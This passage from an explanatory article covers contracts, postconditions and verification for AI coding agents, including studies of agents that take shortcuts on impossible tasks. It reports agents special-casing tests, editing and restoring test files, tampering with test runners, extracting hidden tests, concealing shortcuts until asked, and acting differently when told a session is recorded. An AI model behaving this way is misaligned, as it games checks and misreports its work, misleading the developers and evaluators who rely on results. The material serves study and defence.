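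The researchers then hid the tests from the agents, which reduced passes to nearly zero but also lowered scores on the original tasks. Making the tests read-only kept those scores up and worked well for Opus 4.1, which had mostly cheated by editing tests. It did not stop agents from special-casing or using objects that compare equal to anything.

A third change gave agents an escape value, a fixed phrase that ended the task and flagged it for a person. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, this cut GPT-5's pass rate from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12 per cent. Opus 4.1's pass rate, initially 50 per cent, fell much less.

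The prompt's wording also affected pass rates. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 passed 92 per cent with a loose prompt and 1 per cent with the strictest one, which told it not to tailor its code to the tests. The strictest prompt reduced o3's pass rate from more than 85 per cent to 33 per cent.

A pass is strong evidence of a shortcut but not quite proof. The loosest prompt included an instruction to pass all the tests, so an agent that gamed the tests was following part of its instructions. Even under the strict prompt, an agent given a one-off task might believe that the test is right and the description out of date. Agents rarely passed when the tests were hidden, and most of those passes seemed to come from programs written to handle unexpected tests, not from knowledge of the tests.

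### Newer models on the same tasks

Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, ran the LiveCodeBench tasks on three newer Claude models, which had tools and could edit the tests:

| Model | One-off tasks passed | Conflicting tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

Every shortcut was special-casing, and no agent left an edited test behind, so making the tests read-only would have changed little. The older Claude models had mostly edited tests, but they were working on SWE-bench, so the difference may come from the tasks rather than the models.

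These agents seem to have understood what they were doing. When asked for a final report, they disclosed the special case in all 55 shortcuts that Ghosh examined. During the task, Sonnet and Opus did not mention it in any of their 52 shortcuts. In 16 of the 55, the agent wrote the special case before running any tests, so special-casing was not always a last resort.

On 60 one-off tasks, Sonnet took 22 shortcuts with the standard prompt. Adding the sentence "This session is recorded." reduced that to 6, and adding an instruction not to special-case tests reduced it to 1. Sonnet's success on 30 unaltered tasks stayed about the same.

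Adding a sentence to the instructions can also make shortcuts more common. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave similar tasks to GPT-5.6-luna, which took shortcuts in 7 per cent of runs when it worked alone. It took them in 30 of 68 runs when the instructions added that code passing the visible tests is accepted. The added sentence only described the contract, and the instructions still forbade shortcuts. Claude Opus 5.5 followed that rule in every run.

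Stricter instructions have helped other models less. *Section 4a*, a set of notes on one of Anthropic's system cards, gives results for the company's own set of impossible coding problems. Claude Mythos Preview took shortcuts on 37.5 per cent of the problems, or 20.0 per cent when the prompt told it not to. For Claude Opus 4.6, the same kind of prompt reduced the rate only from 45.0 to 37.5 per cent. Such an instruction is easy to add and worth including, but its effect has to be measured again for each model.

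The problem also occurs outside coding. *CheatBench* (2026), which also covers mathematical research, office work and visual tasks, reports that current frontier models still cheat often.

### A time horizon of 11 hours or more than 270

Most tasks have no contradiction built in, so an evaluator has to decide whether each suspicious success counts. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, faced this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time.

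METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the evaluation or uses a strategy that the task forbids. It detected this more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions extracted information about the hidden tests. In another, it obtained hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depends on how METR scores such runs:

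| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Run discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Counting the runs as failures may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some tasks properly if it had not found a way around them. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR considers none of the three figures robust. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR writes that the review did not change its conclusions.

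Cursor, which sells its own coding model, found a smaller distortion in a public benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 91.16 per cent with the standard test software and 82.03 per cent with a stricter version. On SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark, Cursor's own model had the largest drop of any in the study. The company wrote that its model's standard score on that benchmark combined coding ability with access to known fixes.

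### How to measure the strength of a postcondition

A developer can test a contract before giving it to an agent by checking which wrong programs it accepts. The usual way is to make small changes to a correct program, producing versions called mutants. A good postcondition accepts the original and rejects the mutants.

The company's first specification only requires that no quote be lower than the answer. A second one could add that the answer must be one of the quotes:

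```
specification 1    for every p in q:  lowest(q) <= p

specification 2    for every p in q:  lowest(q) <= p
                   and lowest(q) is in q
```

The correct program goes through the list and keeps the lowest quote so far. Here is how the two specifications treat ten mutants of it:

| What the mutant does | Specification 1 | Specification 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Always returns 0 | Accepts | Rejects |
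| 2. Returns the lowest quote minus 1 | Accepts | Rejects |
| 3. Returns half the lowest quote, rounded down | Accepts | Rejects |
| 4. Returns the lowest quote plus 1 | Rejects | Rejects |
| 5. Returns the first quote | Rejects | Rejects |
| 6. Returns the last quote | Rejects | Rejects |
| 7. Returns the highest quote | Rejects | Rejects |
| 8. Skips the second quote | Rejects | Rejects |
| 9. Skips the last quote of a longer list | Rejects | Rejects |
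| 10. Replaces the lowest quote so far with an equal one | Accepts | Accepts |

Mutant 10 always returns the right answer, so a specification ought to accept it. That leaves nine wrong programs. The strength of a specification is

wrong programs rejected / wrong programs tried,

which is 6/9, or 67 per cent, for specification 1 and 9/9 for specification 2. The score means nothing unless the specification also accepts the correct program. A postcondition that requires the answer to be both above and below 0 rejects all ten mutants, but it rejects every other program too.

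*Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* (2023) introduced a score of this kind for postconditions written by language models. The score is the share of mutants that a correct postcondition rejects on a set of test inputs. It depends on which inputs are chosen. On the list [4, 7, 9] alone, mutants 5, 8 and 9 all return 4, so no postcondition that accepts the right answer could reject them. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) is stricter and treats a set of postconditions as complete only if it accepts the original code and rejects every mutant. *SpecSyn* (2026) uses the score to improve specifications by having a model revise those that accept too many altered programs.

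Mutants like number 10 make the scores hard to interpret at scale. *MutDafny* (2025) generated 118,458 mutants of 794 Dafny programs, and the programs' specifications rejected 82 per cent of them on average. The researchers examined 284 of the surviving mutants by hand and found that 157 were equivalent to the original program, 77 revealed a weak specification, and 50 were unclear. A specification that accepts some mutants may therefore have nothing wrong with it.

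Tests with a perfect score can also accept a program that doesn't do the task. The company's two tests reject all nine wrong mutants ([5, 3, 8] exposes all but mutant 9, which [6, 4, 2] exposes), but the special-casing function passes both. Mutants resemble mistakes by a programmer trying to do the task, whereas special-casing fits the program to the tests, which an agent can do with any finite suite it can read. Specification 2 rejects the special-casing function because it returns 2 for the list [7], and 2 is not one of the quotes.

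### Verified programs with weak specifications

Mutation scores are estimates. Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, look for proof instead. For an input x that satisfies the precondition, let A(x) be the set of outputs that the postcondition allows. They call a specification

- **strong** if A(x) contains exactly one output for every such x;
- **weak** if A(x) contains more than one output for some x;
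- **infeasible** if A(x) is empty for some x, so that no program can satisfy the specification;
- **vacuous** if no input satisfies the precondition, so that every program satisfies it.

For the list [5, 3, 8], specification 1 is weak because it allows every whole number up to 3, while specification 2 is strong because it allows only 3.

To show that a specification is weak, their tool looks for a mutant that Dafny also verifies and an input on which the mutant and the original give different outputs. To show that a specification is strong, it writes a small program that calls the function twice with the same input. Dafny then has to prove that the two outputs are equal, using only the function's contract and not its code. This is possible only if the contract allows at most one output for that input.

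One function in their data calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no gap is too large. Its specification requires only a result of at least 0, so a program that always returns 0 also passes verification. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum gap of 1, the original program returns 462.

Silva and colleagues examined 3,910 functions that Dafny had already verified, from two benchmarks, and showed that 3,323 of the specifications (85 per cent) were weak. This figure doesn't describe Dafny programs in general, because most of the functions come from VeriEquivBench, whose creators had a model write one strong and one weak specification for each problem. It is more informative that, among VeriEquivBench files with a single function, 70.2 per cent of the specifications labelled strong were weak. In the other benchmark, where people had assigned the labels, 51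 of 218 specifications were weak, and 20 of the labels were wrong about strength.

A weak specification is sometimes appropriate. If two suppliers quote the same lowest price, a function that returns the supplier's name could reasonably return either. A strong specification can also be wrong. If the company wanted the lowest quote from an approved supplier, specification 2 would still allow exactly one answer, but that answer could be a quote from an unapproved supplier.

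Formally verified software can have weak specifications too. Silva and colleagues describe IronFleet, a distributed system verified in Dafny. Its code executed each request only once, even if the request arrived twice, but the specification did not require this. Other researchers removed the protection with a small patch, and the system still passed verification. The same gap could cause a payment system to pay a supplier twice.

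Such gaps matter more as models get better at proofs. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave models formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the specifications in Dafny, 44 per cent in Verus and 27 per cent in Lean. On a related set of Dafny proofs, success had risen from 68 to 96 per cent within a year. These rates count programs that satisfy their specifications, so if a specification is weak, a program can count as a success without doing what the specification's author wanted.

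### Stronger conditions and protected checks

*EPISTEME* (2026) divides the shortcuts in ImpossibleBench into tampering with the test file and tailoring code to a faulty test. The two need different remedies. A stronger condition lets fewer programs pass, but an agent that can edit the check can delete that condition. Removing write access prevents such edits but doesn't make the check stricter.

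| Shortcut | Does a stronger condition remove it? | Does denying write access remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Special-casing the tested inputs | Yes, if it covers inputs the agent can't predict | No |
| A trivial program that satisfies a weak specification | Yes | No |
| Returning an object that equals anything | Yes, if it also fixes the type of the result | No |
| Giving different results for the same input | Yes, if it requires equal results for equal inputs | No |
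| Editing the tests or the specification | No | Yes |
| Changing how the tests run or report | No | Yes, if the tests run where the agent can't reach them |

The method in the last row can defeat a whole benchmark. According to *Every Model Cheats* (2026), researchers at UC Berkeley built an agent that scored 100 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by interfering with the test run so that it reported every test as passed, which means that adding tests would not have lowered its score.

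Formal proofs need the same protection because a verifier like Dafny lets a programmer mark a statement as assumed. An agent that assumes what it should prove has in effect edited the check. The validator by Silva and colleagues therefore accepts new text only in marked places. It regenerates everything else from the original file, compares the two byte by byte, and rejects any added statement that Dafny would accept without proof.

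For ordinary tests, Ghosh waited until the agent's container had stopped, copied its files, and ran a hidden set of correct tests on the copy in a new container. This protects the final verdict, but comparing files before and after the task can still miss a temporary edit. In three runs, Sonnet changed the impossible test so that it would pass, ran the tests, and restored the file in its next call. Only the record of calls showed the change. The edit may have been a harmless way to check whether the other tests passed, but in at least one run the agent then special-cased the input.

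Hidden tests are a stronger condition, but they depend on the agent being unable to read them, and GPT-5.6 Sol extracted information from a hidden suite through its own submissions. They may also add less than expected. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared hidden tests with an LLM judge of the agent's work on LiveCodeBench problems. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, and the hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

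An LLM judge can help because special-casing is often plain in the code even when every tested output is right. In Ghosh's study, one caught all 55 shortcuts, while fixed rules applied to the record of calls and files caught 27. Larger programs are harder to judge. The monitors Zhong and colleagues tried caught 86 to 89 per cent of the shortcuts on LiveCodeBench but only 42 to 65 per cent on SWE-bench. One monitor missed a case in which Opus 4.1 fitted its code to a faulty test and described the change as backward compatibility.

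## What holds when contracts are chained from step to step

A good check on one step does not guarantee the result of a long task, because each step builds on what earlier steps handed over. Programmers combine contracts with a rule that goes back to Hoare's 1969 paper. Two steps can run one after the other as a single larger step if

postcondition of the first ⇒ precondition of the second,

where ⇒ means that whenever the left side is true, the right side is true as well. For example, "the amount is above 0" implies "the amount is not negative", but not the other way round.

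### A sound chain with a wrong amount

The bill-paying agent's three steps could have these contracts:

```
read     ensure    amount > 0, and amount appears in the invoice
                   supplier is in the company's register

match    require   amount > 0
                   supplier is in the company's register
         ensure    order exists, belongs to supplier and is unpaid
                   amount = old amount, supplier = old supplier

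pay      require   amount > 0
                   order exists, belongs to supplier and is unpaid
         ensure    the bank's ledger shows one payment
                   of amount to supplier
```

Both handoffs satisfy the rule, but the second does only because the matching step's contract requires it to return the amount unchanged. Without that clause, the matching step could return any number, and the payment step might receive an amount of 0 or less.

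Suppose an invoice shows a subtotal of 1,000 euros and a total of 1,190 with tax, and the reading step records 1,000. That number is positive and appears in the invoice. The matching step finds the unpaid order, the bank pays 1,000 euros, and the payment appears in its ledger. Every condition in the chain was true, but the supplier is still owed 190 euros. The chain preserves what the reading step's contract guarantees, but that contract didn't require the amount to be the total.

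A later step can catch such an error only if it has information that doesn't come from the faulty record. The matching step has the order, so it could compare the two amounts. This would catch the error if the order states 1,190 euros. If the order lists prices before tax, the wrong amount passes the check and the right one would fail.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* sets three further conditions for agents that repair their own results: the types must match, the first agent must not be allowed to do anything the second one's rules prohibit, and a repaired result must still satisfy the next step's precondition. If the next step requires an amount above 0, a reading step that replaces an illegible amount with null breaks the last condition.

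### VeriMAP, a planner that writes the checks

A developer can write these contracts by hand for a task that repeats. For tasks that differ each time, Xu, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, have a model write them. Their system, VeriMAP, works as follows:

1. A planner, GPT-4.1 in the main tests, splits the task into subtasks and arranges them in a graph that shows which subtasks need which results.
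2. For each subtask, it writes an instruction, names the inputs and outputs, and adds verification functions. Some are Python assertions. Others are criteria in plain language, for example that a summary must mention certain terms.
3. A smaller model, GPT-4o mini, carries out each subtask without seeing the overall task.
4. A program runs the Python functions, and GPT-4o mini judges the others. A result has to pass all of them.
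5. After a failure, the small model gets the error message and tries again, with three attempts by default. If it still fails, the planner writes a new plan and the work starts again from the top, up to a default limit of five rounds.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. "General check" means a model judges each result against the subtask's instruction, without using any functions from the planner.

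| Dataset | GPT-4.1 alone, with tools | Plan without checks | Plan with general check | VeriMAP, single pass | VeriMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG (questions about news articles) | 68.4 | 67.0 | 77.6 | 75.4 | 78.2 |
| HumanEval (short Python functions) | 90.2 | 78.9 | 89.0 | 91.2 | 93.9 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (harder programs) | 36.5 | 28.4 | 28.4 | 31.1 | 40.5 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 91.8 | 57.2 | 87.0 | 89.2 | 93.6 |
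| Olympiads (competition maths) | 40.8 | 21.4 | 29.0 | 32.0 | 41.2 |

VeriMAP has the best score on every dataset, and on the two hardest it beats the general check by 12 percentage points. Its lead over GPT-4.1 working alone is often small, at 0.4 points on Olympiads and three of the 74 tasks on BigCodeBench-Hard.

The choice of planner also matters. With o3 as the planner, VeriMAP scored 68.4 per cent on Olympiads, compared with 58.6 for o3 alone. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, it scored 64.6 per cent on MultiHopRAG, below both Claude alone (84.4) and a plan without checks (74.2).

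In the single-pass version, according to the paper's appendix, results that failed a check still went to the next subtask. This version still scored 32 points higher on GSM8K than the plan without checks. Since no results were rejected, the difference probably comes from better plans and from the structured, named results, which the plan without checks lacked. Retrying and replanning after failed checks added another 2.7 to 9.5 points, depending on the dataset.

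Most of the remaining wrong answers in maths had passed every check. On Olympiads, VeriMAP got 58.8 per cent of the tasks wrong, and Xu and colleagues report a false positive rate (wrong answers that passed) of 55.4 per cent. On GSM8K, both figures are 6.4 per cent. Xu and colleagues don't give the denominator for these rates, but the figures are consistent only if the rates are shares of all tasks. The checks were stricter for programs, where the planner could write more of the checks in Python. On BigCodeBench-Hard, 23.0 per cent of the tasks ended in a wrong program that passed, but the checks also rejected a correct program in 21.6 per cent of the tasks.

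One Olympiads problem shows how a later step can catch an earlier mistake. It gives an equation in x and a, and asks whether some value of x is never a solution, whatever a is. Solving for a gives

a = −(x⁴ + x³ − 2x²) / (x⁴ − 3x² − 4).

Only x = 2 is correct. The denominator is also 0 at x = −2, but the numerator is 0 there too, so the original equation holds for every a. The plan with a general check and VeriMAP's plan both produced the two candidates at the second step. At the third, the general check accepted −2 without using the expression from the first step. VeriMAP's third step also received that expression, and a Python check on it exposed the error.

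The planner writes both the instructions and the checks, so if it misunderstands the task, the same error can appear in both. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a weaker planner may produce worse plans and checks.

### Contracts for a whole session

VeriMAP checks what each subtask produces. Other contracts cover an agent's conduct throughout a session, such as a long conversation with a customer. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, defines such a contract as C = (P, I, G, R):

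- P is a set of preconditions, for example that the customer has logged in.
- I is a set of invariants, which must hold at every turn, for example that no reply contains another customer's data.
- G is a set of governance rules, which limit the agent's actions, for example the size of a refund.
- R is a set of recovery mechanisms, which state what to do after certain violations.

Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, use a similar name for limits on an agent's tokens, time and money.

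Invariants and governance rules can be hard or soft. A single hard violation breaches the contract, while the agent may break a soft rule, such as one about tone, if it recovers soon enough. Because a model's behaviour varies between runs, Bhardwaj defines compliance with three numbers. An agent (p, δ, k)-satisfies a contract if, whenever the preconditions hold at the start of a session,

1. with probability at least p, it breaks no hard rule at any turn, and
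2. with probability at least p, whenever the share of soft rules it follows falls below 1 − δ, the share is back to at least 1 − δ within k turns.

For a contract with ten soft rules, setting p = 0.95, δ = 0.2 and k = 2 means that at least 95 per cent of sessions must have no hard violations. In at least 95 per cent of sessions, the agent must also recover within two turns whenever it follows fewer than eight soft rules, by following at least eight again. The requirement on hard rules is stricter than it may look because it covers the whole session. If an agent has a 99 per cent chance of avoiding a hard violation on each turn, independently of other turns, it has only an 82 per cent chance of completing 20 turns without one (0.99²⁰).

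### The drift bound

An agent may also move away from its contract gradually. Bhardwaj measures this with a drift score D between 0 and 1. By default, 60 per cent of the score depends on how far the agent falls short of its rules, and 40 per cent on how much its recent mix of actions differs from a reference session. The model for how the score changes is

dD = (α − γD) dt + σ dW.

Here α is the rate at which behaviour drifts without correction, γ is the strength of recovery, and σ dW is random noise. Drift and recovery balance at a long-run average drift of α/γ, which is 0.2 if α is 0.02 and γ is 0.10.

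The bound holds if drift follows this equation. That requires constant α, γ and σ, recovery proportional to the drift, and Gaussian noise that is independent from one moment to the next. The equation also allows a negative drift score, which the definition rules out. Bhardwaj requires γ to be greater than α, which keeps the average below 1. But the score can never exceed 1, so this guarantee means little unless γ is several times α.

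A low drift score also doesn't mean the work is right. An agent that calls its usual tools in the usual proportions and follows every rule can still read the subtotal from each invoice instead of the total.

In 1,980 sessions with seven models, agents with contracts complied with 88 to 100 per cent of the hard constraints, and the estimated drift bound stayed below 0.27. The monitor detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session that agents without contracts missed. Those agents presumably had no monitor, so the count shows that monitoring finds violations, not that contracts prevent them. Recovery succeeded in 17 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model. The framework still let some rule violations through when it served as a baseline in Soteria's tests.

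### How reliable are five steps in a row?

To estimate the reliability of a chain, Bhardwaj multiplies the probabilities that each step satisfies its contract and that each handoff works. Suppose there are five steps at 95 per cent each and the handoffs never fail. The chain then succeeds with probability

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.774.

If each of the four handoffs works only 99 per cent of the time, this falls to 74.3 per cent.

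Multiplying is exact only if the steps fail independently. Without that assumption, one can still work out a worst case. Each step fails on 5 per cent of tasks. If no two steps ever fail on the same task, the failures affect 5 × 5 = 25 per cent of tasks, and the chain succeeds on the other 75 per cent. The failures can't affect more tasks than that. In general, the success rate of m steps is at least

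p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ − (m − 1),

or 0 if this is negative. For the five steps, that is 4.75 − 4 = 0.75. In the best case, all five fail on the same tasks and the chain succeeds 95 per cent of the time.

| Reliability of each of five steps | Worst case | Independent failures | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 95.1% | 99% |
| 95% | 75% | 77.4% | 95% |
| 90% | 50% | 59.0% | 90% |
| 80% | 0% | 32.8% | 80% |

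For very reliable steps, the worst case is close to the product. For weaker steps, it guarantees little or nothing.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* tested the assumption that agents fail independently on 18,000 retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy. Two agents worked in sequence, and fixed code scored both. When both ran the same model, Mistral Small 24B, they both failed 90.0 per cent of the tasks that at least one of them failed. The correlation between their failures was 0.916, where 0 means no association and 1 means they always failed together. Giving the second agent a different model significantly reduced the association. Choosing that model from a different vendor did not reduce it further, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

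This dependence makes a chain more likely to succeed. Suppose two steps each fail on 5 per cent of tasks, with the same 90 per cent overlap. Both then fail on about 4.7 per cent of tasks and at least one fails on 5.3 per cent, so the chain succeeds 94.7 per cent of the time. If the failures were independent, it would succeed 90.3 per cent of the time.

The same overlap makes a backup much less useful. Suppose the second agent repeats the first agent's work in case the first one fails. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.25 per cent of tasks. With the overlap, they fail together about 19 times as often. A reviewer that runs the same model as the writer may have the same problem.

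A team can get a better lower limit on a chain's success rate than the worst case by measuring how often steps succeed together. In a four-stage test with 717 tasks, *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* calculated that the lowest success rate consistent with the results for single stages and pairs, allowing for sampling error, was 24.6 per cent. Adding the results for groups of three raised it to 41.2 per cent. If the team can run the whole chain, it can count how often all the stages succeed together. All these figures apply only to the task mix, models and step order that the team measured.

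### ContrAgent and the two sides of a handoff

These reliability figures don't show which side of a handoff caused a failure. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* presents ContrAgent, a system that makes this distinction. In its contracts, such as the one on refund limits described earlier, the assumption covers the agent's environment, including other agents, and the guarantee covers the agent's own calls. The agent breaks the contract, and is at fault, only if the guarantee fails while the assumption holds. This resembles Meyer's division of blame between a caller and a routine.

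Both parts are formulas with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Two guarantees for a refund agent might be:

```
no refund until approval
always (refund → eventually confirmation)
```

ContrAgent turns each formula into a small program that follows the record of calls and can block a refund that comes before approval. Like Soteria's monitor, it can't enforce the second guarantee by blocking, but at the end of the session it prompts the agent to send any missing confirmation. The contract has failed if the agent still doesn't send it.

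The researchers tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, where a customer service agent has to follow a written procedure, with 40 tasks in each of seven domains. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Method | Permitted tasks completed (%) | Forbidden tasks blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91 | 32 |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64 | 94 |
| A second model judges each call | 24 | 98 |
| ContrAgent | 90 | 98 |

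With the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompt blocked only 45 per cent of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98 per cent. Under ContrAgent, the agent completed fewer of the permitted tasks, 68 per cent, because a monitor can't make an agent more capable.

The contracts did less well on 5,435 recorded runs in which agents had broken the procedure, catching 75.1 per cent of them. Correcting errors in how the system recognised the most influential event would have raised this only to 75.4 per cent. The researchers conclude that the contracts did not cover the violations they missed.

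ContrAgent also found broken rules in runs that had passed a benchmark. Claude 3.7 reached the right final state in all four attempts on 25 to 60 per cent of τ²-bench tasks, depending on the domain, but there was no task on which it also followed every contract in all four. Most of these failures came from breaking a minor rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. With that rule excluded, the model met both conditions on 59, 26 and 19 per cent of tasks in the three domains.

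Under the chaining rule, one agent's guarantee could serve as the next agent's assumption. ContrAgent currently checks each contract separately, and the researchers leave combining contracts across agents to future work.

### What retries add and what they can hide

VeriMAP and ContrAgent both let a model try again after a failed check, and under favourable assumptions this helps a great deal. Suppose 10 per cent of a step's results are wrong, and the check catches 80 per cent of those and passes every right result. Of 100 results, it accepts 90 right ones and 2 wrong ones and rejects 8. If the step retries until a result passes, and each attempt has the same probabilities, the share of accepted results that are wrong is

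2 / 92 ≈ 2.2 per cent.

The probability that five such steps are all correct is (90/92)⁵ ≈ 0.90, compared with 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59 without checks. Checking increases the number of attempts by only about 9 per cent.

This assumes that a retry is as likely to succeed as the first attempt. Suppose instead that the model reads nine invoices in ten correctly and misreads the other on every attempt, perhaps because its layout is unusual. The first-attempt error rate is still 10 per cent, but each retry is another chance for a misreading to be accepted. With unlimited retries, all the misread invoices eventually reach the payment step, and the five-step figure returns to 59 per cent. With a limit of three attempts, about half of them get through (1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49), and a person can deal with the rest.

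The error message can have the same effect on invoices that the model could have read correctly. Suppose the model misreads the total of 1,190 euros as 1,790, and the check returns an error saying that 1,790 does not appear in the invoice. On the retry, the model returns the subtotal, 1,000, which does appear, so the wrong total now passes the check.

Let s be the share of rejected results that come back with a hidden error of this kind, and assume that the others come back right. The final error rate per step is then 2 per cent + s × 8 per cent:

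| Share of rejected results that return with a hidden error | Wrong results per step | All five steps right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 90% |
| Half | 6% | 73% |
| All | 10% | 59% |

In the last row, the chain is no more accurate than it would be without checks, although every result has passed one.

VeriMAP's results on Olympiads are consistent with this. Its checks triggered many retries and accuracy rose by 9.2 points, but nearly all the remaining wrong answers had passed the checks. Xu and colleagues don't report how many wrong answers passed on the first attempt, so we can't tell from their data how many errors the retries hid. The overlap in failures between two agents with the same model also suggests that repeated attempts may fail together, though those agents were doing successive steps, not repeating the same one.

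A developer can measure the effect by checking a sample of accepted results by hand and counting first attempts and retries separately. In the last row of the table, 2 of the 92 results accepted on the first attempt are wrong, but all 8 accepted after a retry are wrong. A difference like that would be a good reason to send rejected results to a person instead of back to the model.
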